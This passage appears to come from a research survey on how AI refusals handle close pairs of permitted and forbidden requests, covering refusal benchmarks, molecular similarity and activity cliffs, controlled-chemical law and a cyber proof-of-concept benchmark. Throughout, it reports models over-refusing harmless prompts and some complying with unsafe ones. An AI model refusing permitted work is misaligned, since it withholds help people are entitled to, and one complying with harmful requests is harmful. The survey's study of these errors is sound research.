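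## Tests with matched pairs of prompts

Researchers can measure how often real systems get close cases wrong by using matched pairs of requests that share a topic and much of their wording, and checking whether the system answers the permitted one and refuses the forbidden one. Theorems about the best possible classifier do not provide this error rate. A system that refuses both requests is probably reacting to the topic or the vocabulary, and one that answers both has missed what makes the forbidden request harmful. Nobody tries to fool the system in these tests, so they measure ordinary classification errors and over-refusals, not resistance to jailbreaks.

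### XSTest

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe prompts that share vocabulary with unsafe ones. Each is a single English question, and there are ten kinds, with 25 prompts in each. Some contain a word with a second, dangerous meaning, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Others use figures of speech, such as killing time at an airport, or apply a violent verb to a harmless target, such as weeds. Other prompts are about video games, definitions, historical events and the private details of fictional characters.

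The researchers then made minimal edits to turn the safe prompts into 200 clearly unsafe ones. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, became "kill a person". There are fewer unsafe prompts because each one about discrimination or privacy is the contrast for two safe prompts. The unsafe prompts are mainly meant to catch models that answer everything, and Röttger and colleagues say they are not a comprehensive safety test.

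In 2023, Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 21.6% when it ran with its original system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request. Without those instructions, the figures fell to 14% and 15.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the safe prompts, partly refused 2%, and refused all but one of the unsafe prompts. A small model from Mistral answered almost every safe prompt but complied with even the most unsafe ones.

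Error rates varied widely between the ten kinds of prompt. With its system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a harmless context, such as a video game, but only 3 of the 25 about public figures and institutions. Most of GPT-4's refusals concerned fictional characters. The researchers wrote all ten kinds to resemble unsafe prompts, so that resemblance alone does not explain the variation. They attribute the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models were too sensitive to particular words.

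### How 2026 models score

*Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested six models in August 2026, running each once on every prompt from ten public test sets. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies agreed it was one. The sets included JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topic, and FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts chosen to be difficult.

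| Model | XSTest, safe prompts refused | JailbreakBench, harmless prompts refused | JailbreakBench, harmful prompts refused | FalseReject, harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4% | 71.1% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 9% | 95.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 5% | 70.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 9% | 91.8% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 10% | 92.8% | 27.1% |
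| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 3% | 82.5% | 15.2% |

These figures cover only refusals that the model itself wrote. A separate classifier blocked some requests to Opus 5, including another 4% of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts and 18.6% of its harmful ones. Together, the model and classifier refused or blocked 8% of the harmless prompts and 89.7% of the harmful ones.

The safe half of XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models. They may have become better at understanding such questions, or developers may have trained them on similar ones, as the prompts have been public since 2023. False refusals are still common on harder sets, and most recur when the prompt is repeated. When Jordan repeated the refused prompts from outside the harmful sets four more times, each model gave a mixture of refusals and answers on 2% to 15% of them, although other ways of counting disputed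 replies raise the share to as much as 34.5%.

Results from the safe half alone can make a model look better than it is. *PsychoSafe* (2026) describes a version of the open model Qwen3.5-27B with extra training in how to refuse. This version refused only 3.6% of XSTest's safe prompts, but it also refused only 17% of the unsafe contrasts, compared with 59% for the original model.

### Telling requests apart or just refusing more

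In Jordan's test of six models, the three that refused more than 90% of JailbreakBench's harmful prompts also refused its harmless prompts most often. Six models are too few to establish a pattern, but the result is what we would expect if models differ partly in how readily they refuse anything suspicious.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated this readiness from the ability to tell safe and unsafe requests apart. They used signal detection theory, a statistical method common in psychology. Let H be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and F the share of safe ones. Then

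d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F) and c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(F)],

where Φ⁻¹ is the same bell-curve function as in the formula for errors in noise. A higher d′ means that the model's refusals separate the two kinds of request better, and a lower c means that it refuses more readily. A model that refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones has a d′ of about 2 and a c of about 0. If it becomes stricter and refuses 97.7% and 50%, c falls to about −1 but d′ is still about 2. It catches more harmful requests without having become any better at recognising them.

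Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 13 models with 72 system prompts. Every model refused more readily when told to prioritize refusing than when told to prioritize answering, and the average c fell from 0.553 to 0.302. More explicit instructions also lowered c but left the average d′ between 2.35 and 2.41. Developers can therefore trade one kind of error for the other by rewording the instructions, but this is unlikely to make models much better at telling requests apart.

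The models differed much more in d′, from 0.98 for the weakest open model to 2.88 for Claude Opus 5.5, 3.14 for GPT-6 Astra and 4.08 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The last three figures come from only 28 to 30 XSTest prompts each. For the open models, two-thirds of the unsafe requests came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests with no safe twins, so their scores do not measure performance on close pairs alone. Gupta and Tanwisuth did not calculate d′ separately for closer and more distant pairs, which would have tested fairly directly whether small distances cause errors.

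### Does refusal fade with distance?

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2026), in *The Safety Operator*, needed more pairs than the 100 in JailbreakBench, so they had a language model write another 200. They report that models almost never refuse harmless prompts with explicit protective wording, such as a request to explain how to prevent a crime. So they asked for harmless prompts that avoided such wording and shared sensitive keywords with the harmful prompts they were paired with. Google's small model Gemma 3 1B refused about 18% to 20% of the harmless prompts in the combined set.

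The comparison covers two kinds of prompt, and the researchers did not measure how far either kind was from its harmful counterpart, so it does not show a graded effect of distance. Besides adding words, protective wording states a harmless purpose. The near-zero figure comes from a remark about building the dataset, which gives no number of prompts.

Some of the refusals may also have been reasonable. In one JailbreakBench pair, the harmless request is for a program that encrypts a user's files and the harmful one is for ransomware. Dherin and colleagues acknowledge that many of the harmless prompts are dual-use, and they kept this property in the new pairs. The refusal rate also depended on the instructions. When they removed a one-sentence safety instruction, Gemma's refusal rate on the harmless test prompts fell from 19.6% to 11.6%, although the prompts, and so the distances, were the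 same. Its compliance rate on the harmful ones rose from 13.8% to 26.5%.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) come closer to a dose-response test in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of requests from a training set while keeping everything else. GPT-4o then produced three rewrites of each harmless version, each less similar to that version than the last. In their example, the harmful request is about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents. The closest harmless version asks how to open the cabinet and retrieve the documents legally and securely. The third rewrite asks only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

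The researchers trained two small models to refuse the harmful originals and measured how often they refused the harmless versions. In one condition, the training also included ordinary helpful answers, with refusals weighted at 20%. In the other, it included only refusals.

| Harmless version | Llama 3, mixed training | Llama 3, refusals only | Llama 2, mixed training | Llama 2, refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
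| Closest to the harmful request | 71.4% | 100% | 66.9% | 94.7% |
| First rewrite | 70.6% | 100% | 66.1% | 94.4% |
| Second rewrite | 64.3% | 99.6% | 62.3% | 92.0% |
| Third rewrite | 45.4% | 96.4% | 31.7% | 61.9% |

Refusals became less common with distance in all four conditions, but most of the drop came at the last step. For Llama 3 with mixed training, the three steps lowered the refusal rate by 0.8, 6.3 and 18.9 percentage points. Xue and colleagues did not quantify the steps, but they describe the last as the largest shift in meaning. The last step also removed objects and actions and left the request vaguer, which could make refusal less likely. The distances start from requests that the models had learned to refuse, so the results may reflect closeness to training examples more than to a policy's boundary.

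Another weakness is that Xue and colleagues measured refusals by counting replies with phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". Jordan compared a similar method with the two judges. That method gave a refusal rate of 32.8% for GPT-5 mini, compared with 20.9% from the judges, and 7.0% for Opus 5, compared with 11.5% from the judges.

Training affected refusals at least as much as distance did. Before the extra training, this version of Llama 3, modified to remove its safeguards, refused only 3.6% of the closest harmless versions. Xue and colleagues also tried replacing the helpful part of the training data, a much larger general collection, with harmless versions of the harmful requests. Llama 3's refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless prompts fell from 96% to 56%, but the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse on another test rose from 1.4% to 8.0%. Some over-refusal near a boundary therefore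 comes from what developers put in the training data, and they can reduce it without moving the boundary.

The same researchers compared the harmless requests a model refused with those it answered. They found that the refused requests were closer to the sanitised training requests in the model's internal representations. This is weaker evidence that distance causes errors, because the distance depends on the model being tested.

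*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) varies the severity of harmful requests instead of the size of an edit. For requests whose harm lay in the user's intent, the refusal rates at four levels of severity were 0%, 17%, 0% and 17%. In this small test, refusals did not rise steadily with severity.

### Close in wording, far apart in meaning

XSTest's prompts about killing a Python process and killing a person differ by two words but have very different meanings. JailbreakBench's requests for file encryption and ransomware are worded differently, but the programs that would satisfy them could share a lot of code. The permitted and forbidden answers are probably more alike in the second pair, even though the prompts are less alike. A near-perfect score on the safe half of XSTest shows that a model rarely refuses safe prompts because they contain alarming words. It is much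 weaker evidence of how the model handles requests whose permitted and forbidden answers would be similar.

The people who build a test choose its pairs, which affects the error rate. Röttger and colleagues looked for misleading vocabulary, while Dherin and colleagues avoided a kind of harmless prompt because it was too easy for models. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) builds pairs that contrast explaining with persuading about the same event or institution. Selection can also depend on a model's behaviour. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) draws on two later paired sets, TwinPrompt and SGXSTest, but keeps only the harmful prompts that a safety-trained model refuses and its counterpart without safety training answers.

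For this reason, refusal rates from different test sets can't show which subject has the narrowest boundary. For example, Saebo and colleagues found refusal rates of up to 62% on safe cyber requests, far above any on XSTest's safe prompts in 2026, but the cyber requests may have been harder.

### From a harmful prompt to a less harmful answer

Tests of refusal usually label the request as safe or unsafe and record whether the model answers. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026) also labelled the answer in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*. Trained annotators wrote 1,250 prompts and sent each to GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 with content filters switched off. People then rated the severity of hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm in every prompt and answer as safe, low, medium or high.

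By the highest of the four ratings, 61% of the answers were less severe than the prompt, 36% were equally severe and 3% were more severe. The 36% is less concerning than it looks, because 396 of the prompts were already safe, so their answers could not be less severe.

| Prompt | Less severe answer | Equally severe answer | More severe answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe (396) | not possible | 364 (91.9%) | 32 (8.1%) |
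| Harmful (854) | 763 (89.3%) | 83 (9.7%) | 8 (0.9%) |
| All (1,250) | 763 (61.0%) | 447 (35.8%) | 40 (3.2%) |

Most of the increases therefore began with a safe prompt. In one case, the prompt only stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, and the model described how the device crushed people's fingers. The annotators rated that answer medium for violence. In the eight cases where a harmful prompt led to a worse answer, the model answered the prompt directly and in more detail. A system that reviewed answers only after harmful prompts would have missed 32 of the 141 harmful answers, though 29 of those 32 were low in severity and none was high.

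Hu and colleagues designed the prompts to cover every level of severity, so the percentages do not describe ordinary use. They also ran six models on XSTest's 450 prompts and 150 others, and 41% of the answers were rated less severe than the prompt, 53% equally severe and 6% more severe. GPT-5 supplied those ratings, and it is not a reliable judge of answers. On the original collection, it found only 48% of the harmful labels that people had given to answers, and only 23% of the harmful labels it assigned were correct. In the second test, some of the answers rated more severe than the prompt were accurate historical or educational answers that GPT-5 had rated as violent.

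OpenAI now bases some of its safety training on the model's output rather than the user's request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes this approach and grades answers on a four-level scale that combines the severity of the possible harm with its likelihood. With the new training, fewer answers to malicious prompts were graded at the highest level and more at the second lowest. A model trained this way can give a permitted answer to a borderline request instead of refusing, so its refusal rate is a less reliable sign of which side of the boundary its outputs are on.

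Severity levels rank outputs but do not measure the edits between them. Removing one instruction might turn a highly harmful answer into a safe one, while another answer might need a complete rewrite to drop a single level.

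## Matched molecules and the legal lists of controlled chemicals

Chemists use software to compare the structures of two molecules and laboratory tests to compare their effects, and neither measurement depends on the other. Researchers can therefore count how often a small edit to a molecule has a large effect, which is much harder to do for prompts and answers. Governments have also used structural similarity for decades to decide which substances to control, so chemistry has a long record of legal boundaries.

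### Measuring similarity between molecules

A molecular fingerprint is a list of ones and zeros that records which structural features a molecule has. Some fingerprints use a fixed checklist of fragments, such as the 166 MACCS keys. For a Morgan fingerprint, software instead examines each atom's surroundings out to a set number of bonds and gives each pattern it finds a position in the list.

Tanimoto similarity is the ratio of shared to distinct parts used in the Shakespeare example, with molecular features in place of words. Suppose one molecule has 40 features, another has 42, and they share 37. Together they have 40 + 42 − 37 = 45 distinct features, so their Tanimoto similarity is 37/45, or about 0.82. Dice similarity is twice the number of shared features divided by the sum of the two counts, here 74/82, or about 0.90. If molecules count as similar when they score at least 0.9, this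 pair qualifies under Dice but not under Tanimoto.

Chemists can also define closeness without a score. A matched molecular pair is two molecules that share a core and differ at one site. Dablander, Hanser and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring QSAR Models for Activity-Cliff Prediction*, required the core to have at least twice as many atoms as either differing part, not counting hydrogen, and limited each of those parts to 13 atoms. Unlike a matched pair of prompts, the two molecules need not lie on opposite sides of any policy.

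### When a small edit has a large effect

Similar molecules usually have similar effects. Exceptions are called activity cliffs, and chemists have discussed them since the early 1990s, as *Advancing the activity cliff concept* recounts. Dablander and colleagues give an example involving factor Xa, a blood-clotting enzyme that some blood thinners block. They show two factor Xa inhibitors that differ only at one site, where one has a hydrogen atom and the other has a hydroxyl group (an oxygen atom bonded to a hydrogen atom). The one with the hydroxyl group is almost 1,000 times as strong.

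Dablander and colleagues defined a cliff as a matched molecular pair in which one molecule was at least 100 times as active as the other. They counted cliffs in data on three proteins.

| Protein | Matched molecular pairs | Activity differs at most 10-fold | Activity differs at least 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor Xa | 21,292 | 14,703 (69.1%) | 1,896 (8.9%) |
| Main protease of the COVID-19 virus | 12,594 | 10,311 (81.9%) | 521 (4.1%) |
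| Dopamine receptor D2 | 35,484 | 31,219 (88.0%) | 461 (1.3%) |

Most small edits had modest effects. Drug researchers chose which of these molecules to make and test, so the percentages may not hold for chemistry in general. Cliffs were about seven times as common for factor Xa as for the dopamine receptor under the same definition of a small edit, so edit size alone doesn't capture an important difference between the targets.

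The structure-activity landscape index combines the two measurements. *On the validity versus utility of activity landscapes* credits the landscape idea to Maggiora and the index to Guha and Van Drie. For molecules i and j with activities Aᵢ and Aⱼ, it is

SALI(i, j) = |Aᵢ − Aⱼ| / (1 − sim(i, j)),

where sim is their similarity. Chemists usually record activity on a logarithmic scale, on which one unit is a tenfold difference in strength. Take an invented pair that differs by 3 units, or 1,000-fold, and has a similarity of 0.9. Its index is 3/0.1 = 30. If the similarity were only 0.4, the index would be 3/0.6 = 5.

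A third invented pair differs by only 0.3 units, about twofold, but has a similarity of 0.99, so its index is 0.3/0.01 = 30, the same as for the first pair. A twofold difference could easily be measurement error, which is one reason to ask whether every activity cliff is statistically significant. *On the validity versus utility of activity landscapes* raises this question. The index is undefined for two molecules with identical fingerprints, because calculating it would require dividing by zero.

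The index measures the change in effect per unit of structural distance. A high value means that a small edit to a molecule can change its effect a great deal, but it does not mean that a policy permits help with one molecule of the pair and forbids help with the other. Both molecules could be harmless at ordinary doses, or a policy could forbid help with both.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

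The activity of molecules near a cliff is harder to predict. *GraphCliff* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) compared prediction methods on 30 protein targets. The best method that used fingerprints had an average error of 0.751 log units on molecules that belong to a cliff and 0.629 on the others. This fits the claim that small distances cause errors, and the researchers defined cliffs from structures and laboratory measurements, not from models' mistakes. Models may make fewer such errors if they have data on one of the two molecules. Dablander and colleagues tested nine prediction methods, which missed many cliffs when neither molecule's activity was known but found substantially more when one was.

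Structural distance alone is a poor predictor of how much activity will change. In one collection with many cliffs, Kim and colleagues compared the fingerprint distance within each cliff pair with the difference in activity and found a rank correlation of only 0.11, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. The correlation was bound to be somewhat weak, because a pair counted as a cliff only if its molecules were very similar by at least one measure and their activities differed at least tenfold, which left less variation to explain. Distances from two standard neural networks had correlations of 0.04 and 0.10, and those from a network designed for cliffs reached 0.21.

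Cuccarese (2026), in *Predicting Activity Cliffs for Autonomous Medicinal Chemistry*, used 25 million matched molecular pairs from 50 protein targets to study where on a molecule a small change most affects activity. Simply ranking positions by the size of the core they were attached to predicted the average change in activity nearly perfectly, because smaller cores in the data tended to carry larger modifications, and larger modifications generally had larger effects.

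Cuccarese then divided each change in activity by the size of the modification to find positions where small edits have unusually large effects. Ranking by core size now did worse than chance. A model with 11 structural features put the most sensitive position first for 53% of molecules, compared with 27% for random guessing. A chemist using it would test an average of 2.1 positions to find the most sensitive one, instead of 3.1.

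Predicting which kind of change would have the largest effect at a position was much less successful. The average rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.268, but a model trained on shuffled data reached 0.199. On unfamiliar cores the correlation was −0.31, so the predictions tended to reverse the actual ranking. A safety classifier given only the structure might flag a sensitive part of a molecule, but it could not reliably predict what a particular edit there would do.

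### How the choice of fingerprint changes the count

*The Geometry of Activity Cliffs* (Dabrowski-Tumanski, Topolski and colleagues, 2026) compares fifteen ways of representing molecules and measuring the distance between them. For 1,924 compounds tested against the main protease of the COVID-19 virus, it counts the pairs with at least 90% similarity and more than a tenfold difference in activity. The number of these pairs, called activity cliffs, varies greatly with the method used, even though the activity measurements are the same.

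| Representation and similarity measure | Activity cliffs |
|---|---|
| Morgan fingerprint, Tanimoto | 142 |
| Chemeleon (a learned embedding), cosine | 752 |
| RDKit fingerprint, Dice | 7,903 |

Part of this 55-fold difference comes from applying the same cutoff to different scales. For any one fingerprint, a Dice similarity of 0.9 corresponds to a Tanimoto similarity of about 0.82, so a cutoff of 0.9 admits more pairs under Dice than under Tanimoto. Choosing cutoffs that admit the same number of pairs would remove that effect, but different fingerprints would still rank different pairs as most similar.

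Stereoisomers show that a more careful cutoff can't solve the whole problem. They have the same atoms and bonds but a different arrangement in space, and their effects can differ greatly. All six fingerprint methods that Dabrowski-Tumanski and colleagues tested gave every pair of stereoisomers a distance of zero. If a policy permits one molecule in such a pair and forbids the other, no classifier that relies on only one of these methods can label both correctly, and the theorem about well-separated classes doesn't apply.

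Some learned embeddings told stereoisomers apart, but they were less sensitive than the best fingerprints to changes at a single site, and no method was best at both. Under all fifteen methods, data on the dopamine receptor contained more extreme changes than a smooth landscape would produce, so the choice of representation cannot explain every cliff. Still, anyone who compares the number of close pairs in two areas of chemistry has to use the same representation for both and check whether the result holds with a different one.

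### Similar molecules with opposite toxicity labels

In *MolDeTox*, Park, Jang and colleagues (2026) collected pairs of molecules in which only one is labeled toxic. They drew the pairs from ten public datasets that cover 49 endpoints (kinds of harm, such as heart or liver damage). Each pair had to score at least 0.9 on at least one of three measures: fingerprint similarity of the whole molecules, fingerprint similarity of their cores, or Levenshtein similarity of the text strings that represent them.

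The researchers then split each molecule into fragments. They kept a pair only if the molecules shared at least one fragment and each had at most four fragments that the other lacked. They also removed pairs with unusually large differences in weight, solubility and other physical properties. This left 52,885 pairs made from 10,854 molecules.

The pairs show that similar molecules with opposite labels are easy to find in large collections, but not how common they are, since Park and colleagues searched for them. A toxic label here also means something much milder than being on a list of weapons. About 57% of the pairs come from Tox21, a set of laboratory tests for chemicals that interfere with particular processes in cells, and many others concern side effects of medicines. A policy could permit help with both molecules in nearly all of these pairs.

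Park and colleagues used the pairs to test whether language models can make a toxic molecule safer. In the first task, the model had to find the fragments that occur only in the toxic molecule. In the second, it received those fragments and had to supply the replacements. In the third, it had to write out the whole non-toxic molecule. The table gives the scores of OpenAI's GPT-5.2, with and without four solved examples of similar molecules.

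| Task | One fragment to change | One fragment, with examples | Several fragments to change | Several fragments, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the fragments | 41.1% | 54.5% | 3.9% | 14.0% |
| Supply the replacements | 7.9% | 20.8% | 0.2% | 4.7% |
| Write the whole molecule | 4.0% | 15.6% | 0.2% | 3.0% |

An answer counted as correct only if it matched the one molecule or set of fragments on record. A different non-toxic molecule scored zero, so the low figures in the last two rows probably understate what the models can do. Later models may also do better than GPT-5.2, which dates from December 2025.

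Scores were much lower when more fragments had to change, as one would expect if larger edits are harder. But exact matching also penalises longer answers, because one wrong fragment makes the whole answer count as wrong. The test only covers changes from toxic to non-toxic molecules, and success at those is little evidence of how hard the reverse would be.

Urbina and colleagues (2022), in *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, used a drug-design model to search for toxic compounds. In under six hours, it proposed about 40,000 that it scored as highly toxic. The scores were predictions, and the researchers made none of the compounds. *MolSafeEval* (2026) is a benchmark for safety risks in molecules that AI systems generate.

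### Legal lists, families and analogues

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, has three schedules of chemicals that member states must declare and open to inspection. Some entries name a single chemical, and others define a family by fixing part of the structure and letting the rest vary within stated limits. A chemist can check whether a molecule belongs to a family without knowing what the molecule does, and the definition covers members that nobody has yet made.

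A few dozen entries can therefore cover very many chemicals. The *Handbook on Chemicals* that India's Chemical Weapons Convention authority (NACWC) distributes lists 2,236 scheduled chemicals that member states declared between 1997 and the end of 2023. The chemical families on the lists include many more that no state has declared.

A precise definition leaves a molecule just outside it unscheduled, however dangerous that molecule may be. Changing the schedules takes time. Chemistry World's *Chemical weapons watchdog to add Novichok agents* reports that member states agreed on the first additions in November 2019, more than two decades after the Convention took effect. They added whole families of chemicals, and the OPCW (2019), which oversees the Convention, said the changes would take effect on 7 June 2020.

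The Convention's definition of a chemical weapon covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use for a prohibited purpose, whether or not a schedule lists it. Routine monitoring depends on a chemical's structure. Because its illegality as a weapon depends on intended use, one container of a chemical can be legal while an identical container is not.

The United States took a different approach to new drugs in the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act of 1986. The Act covers a substance whose structure is "substantially similar" to that of a drug in one of the two most restrictive schedules. Courts have generally also required a similar or stronger effect on the nervous system, or evidence that the seller claimed or intended one. If the substance is meant for human consumption, the law treats it like a drug in Schedule I, the most restrictive.

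This test can cover substances that legislators never foresaw. Its question about effects also allows for activity cliffs, since a close structural relative with no such effect will often fall outside the law. But Congress chose no fingerprint or cutoff for structural distance, so expert witnesses can disagree about whether two structures are similar enough. In *United States v. Forbes* (1992), a federal court in Colorado held that the definition was too vague to apply to one substance. In *McFadden v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court required prosecutors to prove that a defendant knew the substance was controlled or knew the features that made it an analogue.

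The United States now uses a structural definition to control relatives of the opioid fentanyl. The Drug Enforcement Administration put the class under emergency control in February 2018, and Congress made the control permanent on 16 July 2025 with the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025), the Attorney General may publish a list of substances that fit the definition, but a substance that fits is in Schedule I even if the list omits it. Substances already listed individually in the schedules are not part of the class.

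With a class definition, prosecutors no longer have to argue about similarity in each case, and a manufacturer cannot escape control by making another member of the class. But the class will probably include some substances with little or no opioid effect, because small structural changes can remove an effect as well as strengthen it. To find out which ones, researchers have to meet the requirements for Schedule I drugs. Someone can still look for a drug that has a similar effect but a structure outside the definition.

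Shao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ChemGuard-MS*, measured how well closeness to already controlled compounds predicts later additions to the list. They collected 132 cases in which the United States added a compound to its controlled substances. For each, they decided whether to flag the new compound using only those already controlled, with a cutoff set to flag about 5% of ordinary background compounds. In 25 cases, there were too few earlier compounds to calculate a score.

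Of the other 107 compounds, the screen flagged 90. The result depended strongly on the scaffold, which is the molecule's rings and the links between them, without side groups. The screen flagged 57 of the 58 compounds whose scaffold was already on the list, but only 33 of the 49 whose scaffold was not. Adding predictions of biological activity did not help, as the combined screen flagged 89.

Structural distance therefore identifies variations on known drugs well but new designs less well. Regulators may also have looked for relatives of controlled drugs, in which case the screen partly predicts where they looked. Flagging 5% of background compounds would produce 50,000 alerts in a library of a million.

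### Close molecules and close instructions

A permitted answer about chemistry and a forbidden one often concern the same molecule, in which case the molecular distance between them is zero. For example, a policy may allow a model to explain what a controlled drug does and how doctors treat an overdose, but not how to make the drug. Conversely, two very similar molecules can require quite different production methods.

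A small change in the instructions for a reaction can also determine whether it works. In *onepot-Bench 0*, Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) used their company's laboratory records to build 95 pairs of reactions of a type standard in drug research. The reactions in each pair differed only in the catalyst, and one worked while the other failed. No language model tested chose the working catalyst significantly more often than chance, although 95 pairs are too few to detect a slight advantage.

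The company also asked language models whether each of 640 reactions in eight classes had succeeded. A simple statistical model trained on the company's own data beat every language model in seven of the eight classes. So even if the edit distance between a written procedure and a working version is only one word, someone who obtains the procedure may still need substantial experimental work to find the right word.

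### Refusals of chemistry requests

Shao and colleagues come closest to testing whether structural distance affects refusals. They asked 22 models for practical help with making, preparing or acquiring 100 compounds from records of drugs and other hazardous chemicals, and made the same kind of request about 200 reference compounds that had been inactive in every Tox21 test on record. Half of the reference compounds were fairly similar to something in the hazardous collection (highest Tanimoto similarity between 0.40 and 0.70), and the other half were less similar (below 0.30).

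| Compounds | Replies with an explicit refusal | Replies with substantive help |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous collection | 22.1% | 74.8% |
| Reference compounds, nearer | 5.4% | 91.7% |
| Reference compounds, farther | 6.8% | 89.3% |

Models refused slightly fewer requests about the nearer compounds, although they should have refused more if closeness caused over-refusals. The comparison has limited power because refusals were rare in both reference groups. Even the nearer compounds were also well short of the 0.9 similarity that defines many activity cliffs. The hazardous collection included many ordinary medicines, so a low refusal rate there is not always a safety failure.

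Training can cause over-refusals in chemistry too. *SafeMol* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained models that take both text and molecular structures as input. The training data contained permitted and forbidden requests about the same 618 hazardous molecules, so the models had to use the request, not just the molecule, to decide whether to refuse. One model wrongly refused only 1% of permitted requests about hazardous molecules, but 11% to 16% of ordinary tasks with safe molecules. Before the safety training, it had refused none of those ordinary tasks. The training therefore caused these refusals, but the results do not show whether similarity to hazardous molecules played a part.

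A compound's familiarity may matter more than its edit distance from a permitted one. *onepot-Bench 0* included requests to make 50 benign compounds and 232 others, ranging from sports drugs to chemical weapons. At the highest reasoning setting, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused 39% of the benign requests and 94% of the others, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 7% and 85%. The benign compounds were not structural matches for the controlled ones, so these figures do not show how the models handle close pairs.

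The researchers also tested 201 designer drugs, most of them structural relatives of controlled substances. They scored each model with

A = √(c × q),

where c is the share of benign requests it answers and q is the share of controlled or designer-drug requests it refuses. GPT-5.5 scored about 85% on the controlled substances and 67% on the designer drugs. Since c is the same in both scores, q must have fallen by a factor of (67/85)², or about 0.62. For Fable 5, which scored 84% and 80%, the factor was about 0.91.

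*onepot-Bench 0* suggests that GPT-5.5 mostly recognises established substances and does not assess the risk of unfamiliar ones. That is plausible, but some of the designer drugs are enhancement compounds that no schedule covers, and answering requests about those may be correct. For example, GPT-5.5 refused none of the requests about peptides in the set, while Fable 5 refused all of them.

Refusals also varied when the molecule stayed the same. The researchers identified each of the 282 compounds in the first set by its common name, a registry number and two text notations for its structure. For some categories, the choice of identifier shifted the average refusal rate by up to about 15 percentage points, with no consistent order among the identifiers. The molecular distance between these requests is zero, so it cannot explain the difference.

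Shao and colleagues built a safeguard that judges the molecule and the requested action separately. It blocks a request only if the compound looks hazardous and the user wants to make, change or acquire it. In a test with 82 compounds that came under control after 2016, the system blocked 93.9% of such requests and held the rest for review. Official lists contributed to the decision for 59 of the compounds, and screening by structure and predicted activity caught another 18 on its own. The system also blocked or held 25.1% of the same kinds of request about reference compounds, mostly because it could not confirm a compound's identity or source.

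It allowed 98.3% of requests for descriptions or safety advice, whatever the compound. All 269 requests it wrongly restricted came from two templates, one about the fields on a form for approving sample purchases and the other about editing an existing text. Both used words associated with acquiring or making chemicals, but neither was a request for help doing so.

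## Expert ratings of how far a proof of concept is from an exploit

Remaining work is easier to measure in software security than in chemistry, because researchers can give an AI agent an unfinished attack and check whether it can finish it. A proof of concept minimally demonstrates that a software flaw is real, whereas an exploit uses the flaw to gain something. Defenders need proofs of concept to confirm a flaw and check that a repair works, so a policy may well permit them and forbid exploits. But some proofs of concept only crash a program, and others are nearly finished exploits.

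### Three requests about each flaw

Saebo and colleagues built their benchmark, CyberDualEval, from 430 flaws in real software and in security competitions. Nearly half come from Vulhub, a collection of vulnerable web applications and services, and about a third from the Exploit Database, a public archive. The benchmark has three requests for each flaw, 1,290 in all.

In the analysis phase, an AI agent receives the source code and has to find and explain a vulnerability. In the proof-of-concept phase, it also receives a description of the flaw and has to produce the smallest demonstration of its effect. In the exploit phase, it receives the same material but has to achieve an attacker's goal, such as retrieving private information. For one flaw in the programming language PHP, the analysis explains that the software mishandles an error, the proof of concept crashes PHP, and the exploit gives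 an attacker control of the server. Each phase starts with a fresh workspace, so an agent that refuses one request can still answer the next.

The researchers count every analysis request as safe and every exploit request as risky. This is a policy choice, since authorised testers also write exploits. They had experts rate only the proofs of concept, on the four-level Task Weaponization Score, where a higher level means less work remains to turn the proof of concept into an exploit.

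| Level | What the proof of concept provides | Who could turn it into an attack | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shows that the flaw is real, but gives no useful control | An expert exploit developer, after major new research | 99 |
| 2 | Gives limited control that would help with further work | A seasoned vulnerability researcher | 58 |
| 3 | Gives a dangerous capability that still needs engineering | An experienced offensive security engineer | 80 |
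| 4 | Already does unauthorised harm, or would after a trivial substitution | A competent engineer or even a basic operator | 193 |

The experts had to imagine a correct proof of concept that only proves the flaw, and to ignore any purpose the requester might give. The score therefore applies to the request rather than to any particular answer. If a model wrote a more elaborate demonstration than necessary, turning it into an exploit could take less work than the score suggests. Saebo and colleagues leave rating actual answers to future research.

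Ordinary severity ratings can't replace the score because they describe the damage a successful attack would do, not the work needed to turn a proof of concept into an exploit. A very severe flaw can have a proof of concept that leaves nearly all of that work undone.

### How well the experts agreed

Three security experts, with an average of more than five years' practical experience, rated each proof of concept. The final level was the one that most of them chose, or the rounded average if all three differed. Saebo and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha,

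α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ,

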